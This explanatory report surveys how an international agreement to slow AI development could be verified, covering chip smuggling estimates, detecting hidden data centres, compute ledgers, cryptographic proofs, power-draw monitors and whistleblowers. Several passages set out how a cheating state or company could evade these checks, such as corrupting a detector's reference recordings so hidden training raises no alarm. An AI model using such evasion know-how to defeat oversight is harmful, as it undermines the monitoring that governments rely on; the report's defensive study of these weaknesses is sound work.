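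Smuggling is the best-documented gap in the inventory. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimated with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate was 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000. If the median is right, China could omit about 360,000 H100-equivalents from a declaration without contradicting that evidence.

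Earlier estimates relied on weaker evidence. Researchers at the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable. The same chips may have appeared in several listings, and a smuggler with a regular customer does not need to advertise.

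Customs records can help detect smuggling that nobody has prosecuted, because two countries record the same shipment. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap isn't proof, because countries sometimes classify or value the same goods differently, but investigators can use it to decide where to look.

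The comparison probably worked because the smugglers were evading American rules, so they had a reason to mislead officials along the route but much less reason to mislead Chinese customs. If China joined an agreement and wanted to hide chips from the verifier, its government could alter its own import figures. The verifier would then need records from the chipmakers and the transit countries. Chips smuggled into China have to come from another country, so if the verifier had reliable totals for every country, undeclared chips in China would appear as a shortfall elsewhere.

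Baker and colleagues expect existing chips to be a challenge, although inspectors might be able to verify the locations and owners of many of them retroactively. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if governments could track every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement began. Anyone planning to cheat would have good reason to stockpile chips before then, and would have plenty of warning from the negotiations, so verifiers would need sales records from well before the agreement took effect.

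### What a hidden data centre gives away

When the chip records have gaps, a verifier can look for the data centres that house the chips. A large data centre gives off a lot of heat, which infrared images can detect, and its power lines are visible even in public satellite images. The most distinctive sign is the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts (MW), or roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody has tried to hide them.

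| Size in H100-equivalents | Power for the chips | Cooling equipment | How it looks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for a building of only about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-metre shipping container |

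The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from a single project by Joshua Clymer, whose computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test images but missed the few smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this and note that intelligence agencies may be able to find data centres below that limit.

Concealment makes clusters of every size harder to detect. A state could build one underground, or inside a steelworks that already uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a verifier could not rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. But hiding a cluster can also create new evidence. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre, which satellites would miss. Building it might require one of the few companies with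 experience of such projects, and that company's employees would then know about it.

Suppliers' records can reveal a site that looks ordinary from above. A data centre needs transformers, backup generators, chillers and network equipment as well as chips. If a company orders 30 MW of cooling for a building that it describes as a warehouse, the supplier's delivery records may lead inspectors there. These records are harder to interpret if the buyer uses several front companies or claims to be fitting out a refrigerated store. A site with 100 chips may leave no distinctive records, because it can use the same air conditioners as any office.

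Electricity records may reveal much smaller sites than satellites can. Parshall studied clusters in the United States with as few as 16 H100s, which draw about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 households. Clusters draw power steadily day and night, while most businesses use much less after closing time. Among 796 buildings with an average load of at least 50 kilowatts, Parshall found only six with a load nearly as steady as a cluster's. Inspectors could visit such buildings to see what they contain.

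A cluster that steals its power still leaves a gap in the utility's accounts. The power entering a neighbourhood should equal the total on its customers' meters, plus small losses in the wires. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The utility, BC Hydro, compared power flows at different points in its network to estimate where the power was going, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each of these sites used about as much power as a 16-chip cluster.

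A more careful cheat would put its chips inside a factory that pays for all its electricity. Parshall assumes that the factory must use at least five times as much power as the chips, because chips that drew a larger share of the site's power would be noticeable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s uses about 32 MW with its cooling. Only around fifty industrial sites in the United States are large enough to hide it, so inspectors could visit all of them.

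The cheat could instead spread the chips over many small sites. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 130 clusters of 16 chips, and roughly 235,000 American sites could each hide one. A visit to a random site would have only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding a cluster, but one discovery is enough to expose the scheme. If inspectors visited about 2,650 randomly chosen sites a year, they would have a 95% chance of finding a cluster within two years. By comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out around 30,000 inspections a year. Inspectors would choose from all sites with enough electricity to hide a cluster, rather than from the declaration, so their sample could include sites that the declaration omitted.

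The number of visits needed depends heavily on the assumptions. If small clusters can also hide in much larger hosts, Parshall's estimate for a run of 10²⁶ operations rises to about 6,700 visits a year. For a run of 10²⁵ operations it is about 40,000, because the cheat needs so few sites. These figures assume that inspectors recognise the chips whenever they enter the right building. If they recognised them only half the time, they would need about twice as many visits.

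Parshall also assumes that the meter data have not been falsified, and leaves out sites that generate their own power off the grid. Within one country, the first assumption is usually reasonable because a company cannot easily change its utility's records. But when one government is checking another, the one being checked may own the utility. Electricity data are then no more independent than the declaration, unless the verifier can install its own meters or compare the figures with other evidence, such as fuel deliveries to power stations.

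### Hidden rooms and suspect sites

A declared data centre is a good place to hide undeclared chips, because high heat and power use there would not look suspicious in satellite images or utility records. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem and visit plants during construction to check that the building matches its plans, with no secret rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres. An undeclared hall would take up floor space and need cables and cooling that the plans do not show. Such a hall is harder to find once the walls are up and the chips are running, so older buildings would need a more thorough survey.

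Power meters could also help. If the readings for the declared machines and their cooling add up to less than the reading at the site boundary, something else is using electricity. But a boundary meter accurate to 0.5% could still be wrong by 0.5 MW on a 100 MW site, which is enough to run and cool about 300 H100s. There would also be no gap between the readings if the hidden room had its own generator.

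Inspections can settle whether a site that looks suspicious in images and records is a data centre. Inspectors who enter a building can tell a refrigerated store from a data centre within minutes, but they need a reason to choose that building. Baker and colleagues doubt that satellite images and public information would reveal a well-hidden site, so they class these inspections as a supplement to stronger methods.

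Delaying an inspection gives a cheating state time to remove evidence. A cluster of 100 H100s in a shipping container would be easier to remove than Iraq's electromagnets were, although the heavy power connection and cooling pipes might stay behind. If a state takes a week to approve a visit, inspectors can conclude very little from finding an empty room.

### How far the comparison with nuclear material goes

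Plutonium and AI chips are both physical, hard to make and necessary for the activity that an agreement would restrict, so verifiers can borrow a good deal from nuclear safeguards. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) covers 24 tools used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Krawec looks for an AI equivalent of each. For example, a nuclear plant must submit an itemised list of all its nuclear material. The AI equivalent Krawec gives is a confidential report of all the hardware in a data centre, including chips, memory, network equipment and cooling.

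Krawec rates the feasibility of this report as low because no international body has the authority to demand it. Krawec rates a public database of news, patents, company announcements and shipping data as much more feasible, because independent researchers could build it without permission. Krawec also recommends following the IAEA's practice of checking states' reports against inspection results and other sources. The hardware report particularly needs such a check, because even a complete list of the hardware in one building can't show whether there is more in another.

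Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium. Even an honest operator cannot measure plutonium exactly, but chips can be counted, and each can have a serial number. With good records, the verifier in the earlier example could list the serial numbers of the 20,000 missing chips and question the last known owner of each. The error in a chip balance comes mostly from poor records, which governments can improve.

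Nuclear material is much easier to detect than chips. As Krawec notes, many of the IAEA's tools depend on measuring that material. Chips leave no residue like the one that exposed North Korea. If somebody removes them from a room, no laboratory can tell from the dust how many were there or when they last ran.

Finding undeclared chips is also weaker evidence of deliberate concealment than finding undeclared plutonium. Few organisations have a legitimate use for separated plutonium, whereas thousands of businesses use AI chips, and some would fail to register them through carelessness. It is also harder to define how many undeclared chips would be a serious omission. The IAEA can keep using 8 kg of plutonium as its threshold because the physics of a bomb does not change. A threshold for chips would soon become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with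 fewer of them.

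## Accounting for all the work done on declared computers

A verifier that had found every data centre in a country and counted the chips in each would still not know what those chips were doing. The same chips can run models for customers one day and train a forbidden model the next, in the same building and with no new deliveries for anyone to notice.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that outside auditors check the reports. To check that a report is correct, the auditors would have to confirm that the computing power they can see went where the company claims. To check that it is complete, they would also have to confirm that the company isn't using any computing power they can't see.

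Lifland argues that almost every rule for slowing AI down needs both checks, unless the rule is just to switch the chips off. For example, a rule might require a company to wait some months before its own staff use a new model. Although this rule doesn't mention computing power, an auditor can confirm compliance only by establishing that none of the company's machines is running the model. A rule that a monitor must watch every internal AI agent is hard to verify for the same reason, because the company could follow it on every machine the auditor knows about and ignore it on the rest.

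### A ledger of chip-hours

Dean and Larsen turned the idea into a procedure in which the company keeps a database with an entry for every job its chips run. Each entry records the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours (one chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). For a research job, the entry also includes the job's owner, its code and datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents it started. For a customer's conversation, it includes the account, the model and the amount of text, plus the transcript unless the company has agreed not to keep it.

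Links between jobs make omissions harder to hide. If job 512 started job 513 and the company deletes the entry for 513, the entry for 512 still refers to it. To leave no reference to a job, the company would have to alter every entry that mentions it or run the job outside the logging system from the start.

The company then converts all its chip-hours to a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities in accounting create loopholes. For example, suppose a company uses 100,000 H100s to serve customers and 40,000 newer chips for research. If each newer chip is worth 2.5 H100s, research takes 50% of the company's computing power. If the company counts each as only two H100s, research's share drops to 44%, even though no entry in the log is false. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that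 companies publish their conversion ratios.

Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs. The most important category is "capabilities" work, which covers anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Dean and Larsen admit they cannot define this category precisely. Finally, the company estimates how long its chips sat idle because they were spares, had broken down or were not yet in use.

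The verifier can now draw up a balance like the one for plutonium:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − logged chip-hours − idle chip-hours

A company with a million H100s has 336 million chip-hours to account for every two weeks. If it logs 309 million and reports 24 million as idle, 3 million remain unexplained. Compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart describe it, aims to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

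The idle figure is the hardest part of this balance to trust, because an idle chip produces no code, dataset or transcript for an auditor to inspect. If the company had spent those 24 million hours on secret training and reported them as idle, the balance would be the same. An auditor could test the figure against electricity readings, since a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results about every two weeks, through a channel where the law punishes misreporting. They illustrate the disclosure with a table for two invented companies, in which capabilities research includes customers' conversations that the company later trains on.

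| Use of computing power | Company that has not slowed down | Company that has slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Each disclosure would also list the discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve and describe perhaps 30 projects classified as something other than capabilities research. The auditor would pick these projects at random from the log, in proportion to their computing power, so could not pick any project missing from the log. If a tenth of the computing power classified this way really went to capabilities research, 30 picks would include some of that research about 96% of the time, though a reader would still have to recognise it from the description.

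### What an error of 6% leaves room for

Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could verify a real slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that auditors who took additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then, assuming that companies accept the measures and that the measures work against people trying to defeat them. This figure is a forecast for a proposed scheme rather than an error rate from real audits, and Dean and Larsen are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. They worry particularly about work that a company does on somebody else's computers and about capabilities research that it classifies as something else. A company can drift into either without telling an outright lie, and the totals in its own records would still add up.

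Whether a 6% error is small depends on the rule. Suppose the error is 6% of all the company's computing power. Under the 15% cap on capabilities research that Dean and Larsen discuss, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. That is a serious breach, but 21% is still far below the 66% in their example of a company that has not slowed down. An audit with this error could therefore confirm that a company had slowed down a great deal.

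An audit with a 6% error could not confirm that the company had trained no large model. For a company with a million H100s, 6% equals the output of 60,000 chips, or about 526 million chip-hours a year. At the rate Parshall calculated for hidden data centres, that many chips could finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in eight months, or one of 10²⁶ in about 24 days. To rule out a single run of 10²⁶ operations in a year, the auditors would have to cut their error to about 0.4%.

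The same percentage error can also hide more computing as companies grow. At a company with 10,000 chips, an error of 6% is 600 chips, which would need almost seven years for the same run of 10²⁶ operations. The verifier could accept a fairly loose audit there, but at the largest companies a 6% error is enough to hide an entire training programme.

### Proofs about what the record contains

A company that keeps its own log could rewrite it before the auditor arrives. Cryptography can prevent this with a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the string completely, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same string. In a simple tamper-evident log, the hash for each entry also covers the hash before it:

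hashₙ = H(hashₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If the company sends the latest hash to the verifier every hour, it cannot alter last week's entries without a mismatch that the verifier would notice. But if it never logged a job, all the hashes still match.

Hashes also let a company commit to its records without revealing them. In this scheme, called a cryptographic commitment, the company combines each record with a random number, so that the verifier cannot guess the contents, and hands over only the resulting hash. The verifier can later ask to see 100 records out of a million, and the company must produce exactly the data it committed to. Because the company did not know which 100 the verifier would choose, it had to get all million ready for inspection. However, the company chose which records to commit, so it could have left some out.

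Other methods give evidence of how a company trained a particular model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors that issue "receipts" for the data an AI chip processed and what it did with them, which together describe how the model was trained. A developer without such processors could save the model's weights at regular intervals, and a verifier could re-run a few stretches of the training to check that each leads from one saved version to the next. Either kind of proof of training could show that model A came from the declared data and the declared number of operations, but it would reveal nothing about an undeclared model B. Even for model A, the paper leaves open how to prevent extra computation from entering the run through inputs presented as training data.

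Zero-knowledge proofs, which keep the underlying data private, have recently become much more practical. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) still described such checks on large language models as thousands of times slower than running the models normally. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) then presented FlashProve, which lets a provider prove that a specific model produced a specific response. Anthropic says it could help check whether companies comply with rules that slow AI development.

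The provider first commits to the model's weights, which took about 39 minutes for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the provider can then attach a proof to each response, and that a user can check the proof in about 17 seconds. Proving a response took about 72 times as much work per chip as producing it, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Proving every response would hardly be practical, but at 72 times the work, proving a random one in a thousand would add only about 7% to the provider's computing bill.

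Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is complete and sound in the computer science sense. Even so, other chips could be training a model that appears in no record. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) therefore lists measures to account for undeclared computation alongside zero-knowledge proofs and sampled re-computation.

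### Recording everything that crosses the wall

The verifier could avoid depending on the company's choice of records by placing its own recorder on the network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would intercept every link between a data centre and the outside world. The recorder could send the verifier hashes of the traffic and leave the traffic itself in the building, so the company would not have to reveal its secrets.

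A working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, describes how the rest of such a system might operate between two rival governments. The data centre's operator stores the full traffic and supplies a manifest that explains it. One entry might state that the bytes between two moments contain a certain model's answer to a certain request. The verifier later picks stretches of traffic at random, and the operator must load the stored data for them into a sealed computing facility. Machines there check that the data match the hashes and re-run the work to see whether the declared model gives that answer. Only a result in a format both sides agreed on beforehand leaves the facility.

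The operator can still describe traffic falsely in the manifest, but it can no longer omit traffic unnoticed, because the recorder has made its own list. If the manifest skips ten minutes, the verifier has hashes for those ten minutes and can ask what the traffic was. The network record therefore serves the same purpose as the bank statement in a financial audit. If the manifest falsely describes one stretch of traffic in every thousand, a verifier who challenges 3,000 random stretches has a 95% chance of picking at least one that is falsely described.

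Re-running the work is also difficult, because neither government wants its secrets on a computer that the other controls. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order". The working draft tries to avoid needing one by having each side's own simple devices repeat the same calculations and compare results, in a facility with no outside connection. Less re-running may also be needed. *TOPLOC* introduces a way to record small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations while it generates text, which other parties can check later with a fraction of the original computation.

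Even a perfect match between hashes, manifest and re-run answers covers only the data that entered or left the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* acknowledges that a recorder in this position does not directly prevent covert work inside. The recorder makes the results of that work harder to get out. A company could secretly train a model there, but sending the weights to another site or using the model to answer outside requests would send data over a recorded cable.

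Somebody could instead carry the weights out on a USB stick, so the boundary has to be physical too. Under the working draft, the verifier would monitor who enters and leaves, what equipment they touch, and whether the servers give off suspicious radio signals or sounds. This guarding is a precondition of the draft's scheme, which does not rely on seals alone. The network record then supports a claim of completeness only for that building, and only as far as the guards, sensors and building inspections are sound.

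A verifier can also record traffic inside the building. Baker and colleagues describe recorders that keep random samples of the data going into and out of each AI chip, so that analysts can check whether the cluster ran only the declared code. They expect that tapping the links between a chip and its memory or neighbouring chips will be very difficult. Recorders further out, between servers or racks, are easier to install but capture less of the work.

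They also suggest testing what the cluster's memory contains. The verifier could fill most of the memory with random data and then ask for pieces of it back. If the cluster returns them promptly, that memory cannot also be holding a hidden model. This is one of the few ways to check directly that something is absent, and it works because memory is finite and the verifier knows its size.

A technical mismatch will not always mean that somebody cheated, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit and checking software can misjudge an unusual case. The working draft warns that an agreement would collapse if one side treated every fault as a violation, but that cheating becomes safer if cheats can blame every discrepancy on a malfunction. It therefore proposes that both sides test the system for typical faults beforehand and agree on steps for investigating the rest. *Recent work on AI workload verification*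 (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reports that these tools are not ready as of December 2026. An agreement today to pause training would probably require switching off whole data centres, because nobody could yet verify that they were doing only permitted work.

### Measuring a chip's electrical current

Electricity use is another record that doesn't come from the company's software. Every calculation takes energy, so a power reading limits how much hidden work a chip could have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives a cautious upper bound of this kind. Suppose a rack uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours and its declared work should need between 850 and 950. As much as 150 kilowatt-hours could have gone to something else. If the verifier re-runs the declared work and finds it needs at least 940, that maximum falls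 to 60.

How the current changes over time may reveal more than the total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and took about 200,000 readings a second. The 23.4 hours of recordings included idle time, ordinary use of a language model, undisguised training, and training disguised by one of five methods.

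Earlier experiments had mostly used many examples of training to teach a classifier to recognize it. This works well on familiar cases, but in one study that Kimpson cites, detection dropped to 43% against a disguise missing from the examples. Kimpson instead gave a detector recordings of declared work only, and had it flag anything that looked different. With these recordings as a reference, a verifier doesn't have to anticipate how a company might cheat.

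The detector examined the current in five-second windows and flagged at least 99.9% of those that contained training, whether or not the training was disguised. Kimpson then ran it continuously over a day of recordings, with an alarm that sounded when it flagged three of five successive windows. The monitor caught all 188 complete episodes of hidden training in the recordings, some of them only about five seconds long, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

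An alarm means that the chip did something undeclared, which may or may not have been training. When the chip ran ordinary non-AI programs that were not in the declaration, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. This suits a test of completeness, because any undeclared work is an anomaly if an agreement obliges a company to declare every kind of work. Kimpson compares the alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation.

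The weak point is the reference, which can be incomplete. Kimpson tested the effect of an incomplete reference. The detector uses one set of recordings to learn what declared work looks like and another to decide how unusual a window must be to set off the alarm.

| Recordings in the reference | Alarms on declared work | Hidden training | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All declared work in the first set; text generation and idle time in the second | One in 8.8 hours | All 188 episodes found | None |
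| Only text generation in both sets | Almost constant while the chip is idle | Flagged, but so is declared work | Loud |
| Only text generation in the first set; text generation and idle time in the second | None | All 188 episodes missed | Silent |
| Training mixed into either set | No increase | Can go unnoticed | Silent |

If inspectors forget to include any idle time in the reference, the detector flags it as suspicious because it doesn't match anything recorded. The detector was then in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. This makes it useless, but the verifier can see at once that something is wrong and correct the reference.

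The third row of the table describes an honest mistake with a much worse result. The detector had not learned what idle time looks like, so it gave idle windows high strangeness scores. Because the second set included idle time, the threshold rose from 0.569 to 0.786 to let those windows pass. Hidden training scored between these two numbers, so it raised no alarm, and the verifier would have had no reason to doubt the monitor.

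A company can also prevent alarms by deliberately corrupting the reference. If the recordings contain training, the detector either learns to classify training as normal or sets its threshold too high to flag it. Declared work then looks even less suspicious than before, so no alarm reveals the problem. The verifier therefore has to be present when the reference is recorded and control what the chip runs, much as an inspector who weighs plutonium has to check the scale.

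Verifiers can also test the monitor by running training they know about. The working monitor flagged all of Kimpson's openly run training, while the silently failing monitor in the third row flagged only 0.17% of it, so a single test would have revealed the failure. With some corrupted references, however, the monitor still caught open training but missed disguised training. Verifiers who test only with easy cases, such as open training, can therefore trust the monitor more than they should.

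These results come from one chip running one small model of 168 million parameters, whereas the largest training runs use thousands of chips to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more. The tests also did not include disguises adapted to the detector, which a determined state would use. A real company would have many more kinds of work to declare, and the reference would have to cover each of them. A reference may also go out of date quickly. One that Kimpson built from a few minutes of recordings on a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

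The false alarm rate is uncertain too, because the chip was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours and spent less than half an hour generating text. Even if one false alarm every 8.8 hours were typical of busy chips, a data centre with 100,000 of them would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would need a detector that raises far fewer false alarms, or a fast and trustworthy way to explain almost all of them without visiting the machines.

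## What people inside an organisation can reveal

Every hidden project needs people who could disclose it. Somebody has to buy the chips for an undeclared data centre, wire the building, write the training code and decide not to tell the inspectors. An employee can tell a verifier about a site that appears in no record and that nobody thought to monitor with sensors.

Baker and colleagues counted the people AI companies have publicly credited with work on their models. OpenAI named 287 for GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who would notice a violation. If a company misdescribed a declared training run, the researchers who worked on it and the managers who ordered the deception would know. If the company hid a data centre, the witnesses would also include builders, guards, maintenance staff, suppliers, accountants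 and lawyers.

A verifier can try to learn what people inside an organisation know through whistleblower programmes, interviews or national intelligence agencies. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, partly because they have strong precedents. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal they are. The more cautious view seems right, since the precedents come mostly from companies breaking domestic law, and a government has far more power to keep its staff quiet than a company does.

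### Whistleblower programmes

In a whistleblower programme, the verifier asks employees whether they know of anything that breaks the agreement or contradicts the declaration. Employees can help without knowing that anyone has cheated. Suppose a company declares 40,000 chips in a building, and a technician remembers installing cooling for 60,000. The technician may not know why the numbers differ, but the verifier now has a reason to inspect the building and ask about the difference. If the technician says that the declared number looks right, the verifier has learned only about that building.

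Employees can notice such contradictions only if they see what their employer declared. Baker and colleagues suggest letting them use a supervised computer to check the parts that concern their own work, with the screen hidden from both the company and the verifier. The two sides would agree beforehand on what employees may disclose, so that nobody uses the programme to hand over a model or its code.

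An employee also needs a safe way to report. Encrypted messages offer little protection if the state has cameras in the employee's home or has tampered with the computer. Baker and colleagues propose that the company regularly send relevant staff to an office that the verifier guards. All visits would last the same amount of time, so the company could not identify a whistleblower by the length of a visit.

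The company could avoid sending verifiers the people who know about undisclosed work. Verifiers could compare its staff list with scientific publications and social media, test whether the visitors have the knowledge their jobs require, and check whether each team is about the normal size. These checks might expose an impostor or a suspiciously small team. They would be less likely to expose a secret project whose staff never publish and work for a company the verifier has never heard of.

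### Protection and rewards

Whistleblowers can lose a great deal. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the case to argue for stronger US whistleblower protections. Existing protections for private-sector workers mostly cover reports of particular kinds of lawbreaking, but much of what worries AI researchers is still legal.

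The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections that also cover contractors. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. Congress has been slow to act on AI generally. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor.

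California's SB 53 is already in force but has a higher threshold for reports of danger. Sayidali and colleagues note that the danger must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects employees who report that a developer has violated it. But its protections apply only to staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so they would not cover an electrician who wired an undeclared hall. The EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

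All of these rules leave a gap for a verifier checking completeness. An employee may know that a declaration omits a model without believing that the model is dangerous. Legal protection then depends on whether the omission is illegal. Leaving a model out of an audit under the voluntary White House accord may break no law, so an employee who reports it could have no protection. An agreement that relies on insiders should protect reports of any omission, whether or not it is illegal or the model seems dangerous, and should cover anyone who might come across one.

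Rewards could persuade people to come forward when protection alone does not. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to, and Baker and colleagues report that it paid out about $600 million in 2023. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would offer rewards on a similar scale for reports of chip smuggling.

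A whistleblower paid a share of the fine receives little when the fine is small. If California copied the SEC's percentages, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would yield a reward of $100,000 to $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo put at risk. At the same percentages, a $900 million fine under the EU's rules would yield at least $90 million. Large rewards also tempt people to invent accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when the verifier can confirm a report independently. But honest whistleblowers would then go unpaid whenever a state refused the verifier access to the building they had named. Asylum may matter more than money to a whistleblower who has to flee.

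### Interviews and lie detection

Interviews can produce evidence from people who do not intend to report anything. The verifier questions employees separately about ordinary matters that the declaration should explain, such as what they worked on in March and which machines they used. If the organisation declared that a cluster was idle in March, but two engineers describe fixing its network that month, the verifier has found a contradiction.

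A truthful interview shows only what the interviewee knows. If 300 employees honestly say they know of no other project, the verifier can be fairly sure that the company did not run one openly, but a small separate team could still have run one in secret. People who do know of one can rehearse a story together, and this is easier when both sides have limited the questions to a narrow scope to protect secrets. The verifier should therefore ask about details within that scope that a group is unlikely to have rehearsed.

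Interviews are less useful because people are bad at telling when somebody is lying. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of experiments with more than 24,000 participants. On average, participants judged 54% of statements correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

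Polygraphs, which record breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning, do better than guessing but are poor at screening a workforce. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, the US National Research Council (2003) gave the example of testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed a high level of accuracy. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent people would also fail. If they set it to fail only about 40 innocent people, eight of the spies would pass.

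Suppose a verifier used the more sensitive setting on a company with 500 employees, 20 of whom knew about a hidden project. About 16 of the 20 would fail, along with about 77 of the other 480, for a total of 93. At an honest company of the same size, about 80 would fail, give or take about eight. The verifier could hardly tell the two companies apart by the number of failures, and even at the company with the hidden project, most of the people who failed would be innocent. Trained liars can make the results even less reliable. Aldrich Ames passed two CIA polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

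Baker and colleagues note that more reliable lie detection would strengthen interviews, but they do not recommend developing it because governments could abuse it. For example, a state could use it to ask each of its employees whether they had talked to the inspectors, and the whistleblower programme would collapse.

### National intelligence

Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers without the other state's cooperation, so they can reach people whom that state would never send to an interview. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, passed its designs to the Soviet Union while the project was still secret from the American public.

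An intelligence agency's questions to its sources depend on what it already suspects. A well-placed source can reveal a site directly, but other governments may be unable to check the report because the agency will not identify the source. The source may also lie, as some Iraqi defectors did before the 2003 war. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. They doubt that states would let an international body do its own spying, because this would expose those states to new risks.

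States with weak intelligence services might rely on states with stronger ones. In an agreement between the United States and China, a third country could reason that each has a strong incentive to catch the other cheating. This is reasonable as long as they remain rivals. But if both were cheating, each might prefer to keep quiet about the other, and the third country would not learn of either violation.

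### How likely somebody is to talk

Suppose n people know a secret, and each has the same chance p of revealing it in any given year, regardless of what the others do. One person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p, so all of them stay silent for t years with probability (1 − p)ⁿᵗ. The chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

If each of 500 people has a 1% chance of leaking a secret per year, the probability that it comes out within a year is about 99%. If each person's chance is 0.1%, the probability drops to about 39%, and with only 50 people at that same chance, it drops to about 5%. These estimates depend heavily on each person's chance of leaking, which nobody knows.

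Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated p, the chance per year that any one person exposes a secret, from three American scandals: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden exposed; the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic science. For each scandal, Grimes used the number of people who could have talked and the number of years before exposure, and assumed that the secret was at least as likely as not to have come out by then. The estimates ranged from about 4 to about 245 in a million.

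| Yearly chance that one person leaks | 50 people, one year | 500 people, one year | 500 people, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.0245% (highest estimate by Grimes) | 1% | 12% | 46% |
| 0.0004% (lowest estimate by Grimes) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% |

Grimes wanted to show that enormous conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing involving 411,000 people, would soon be exposed. The same numbers are discouraging for verifiers, who worry about much smaller groups. At his lowest estimate of the leak rate, about 500 people could keep a secret for 25 years with only a 5% chance of exposure.

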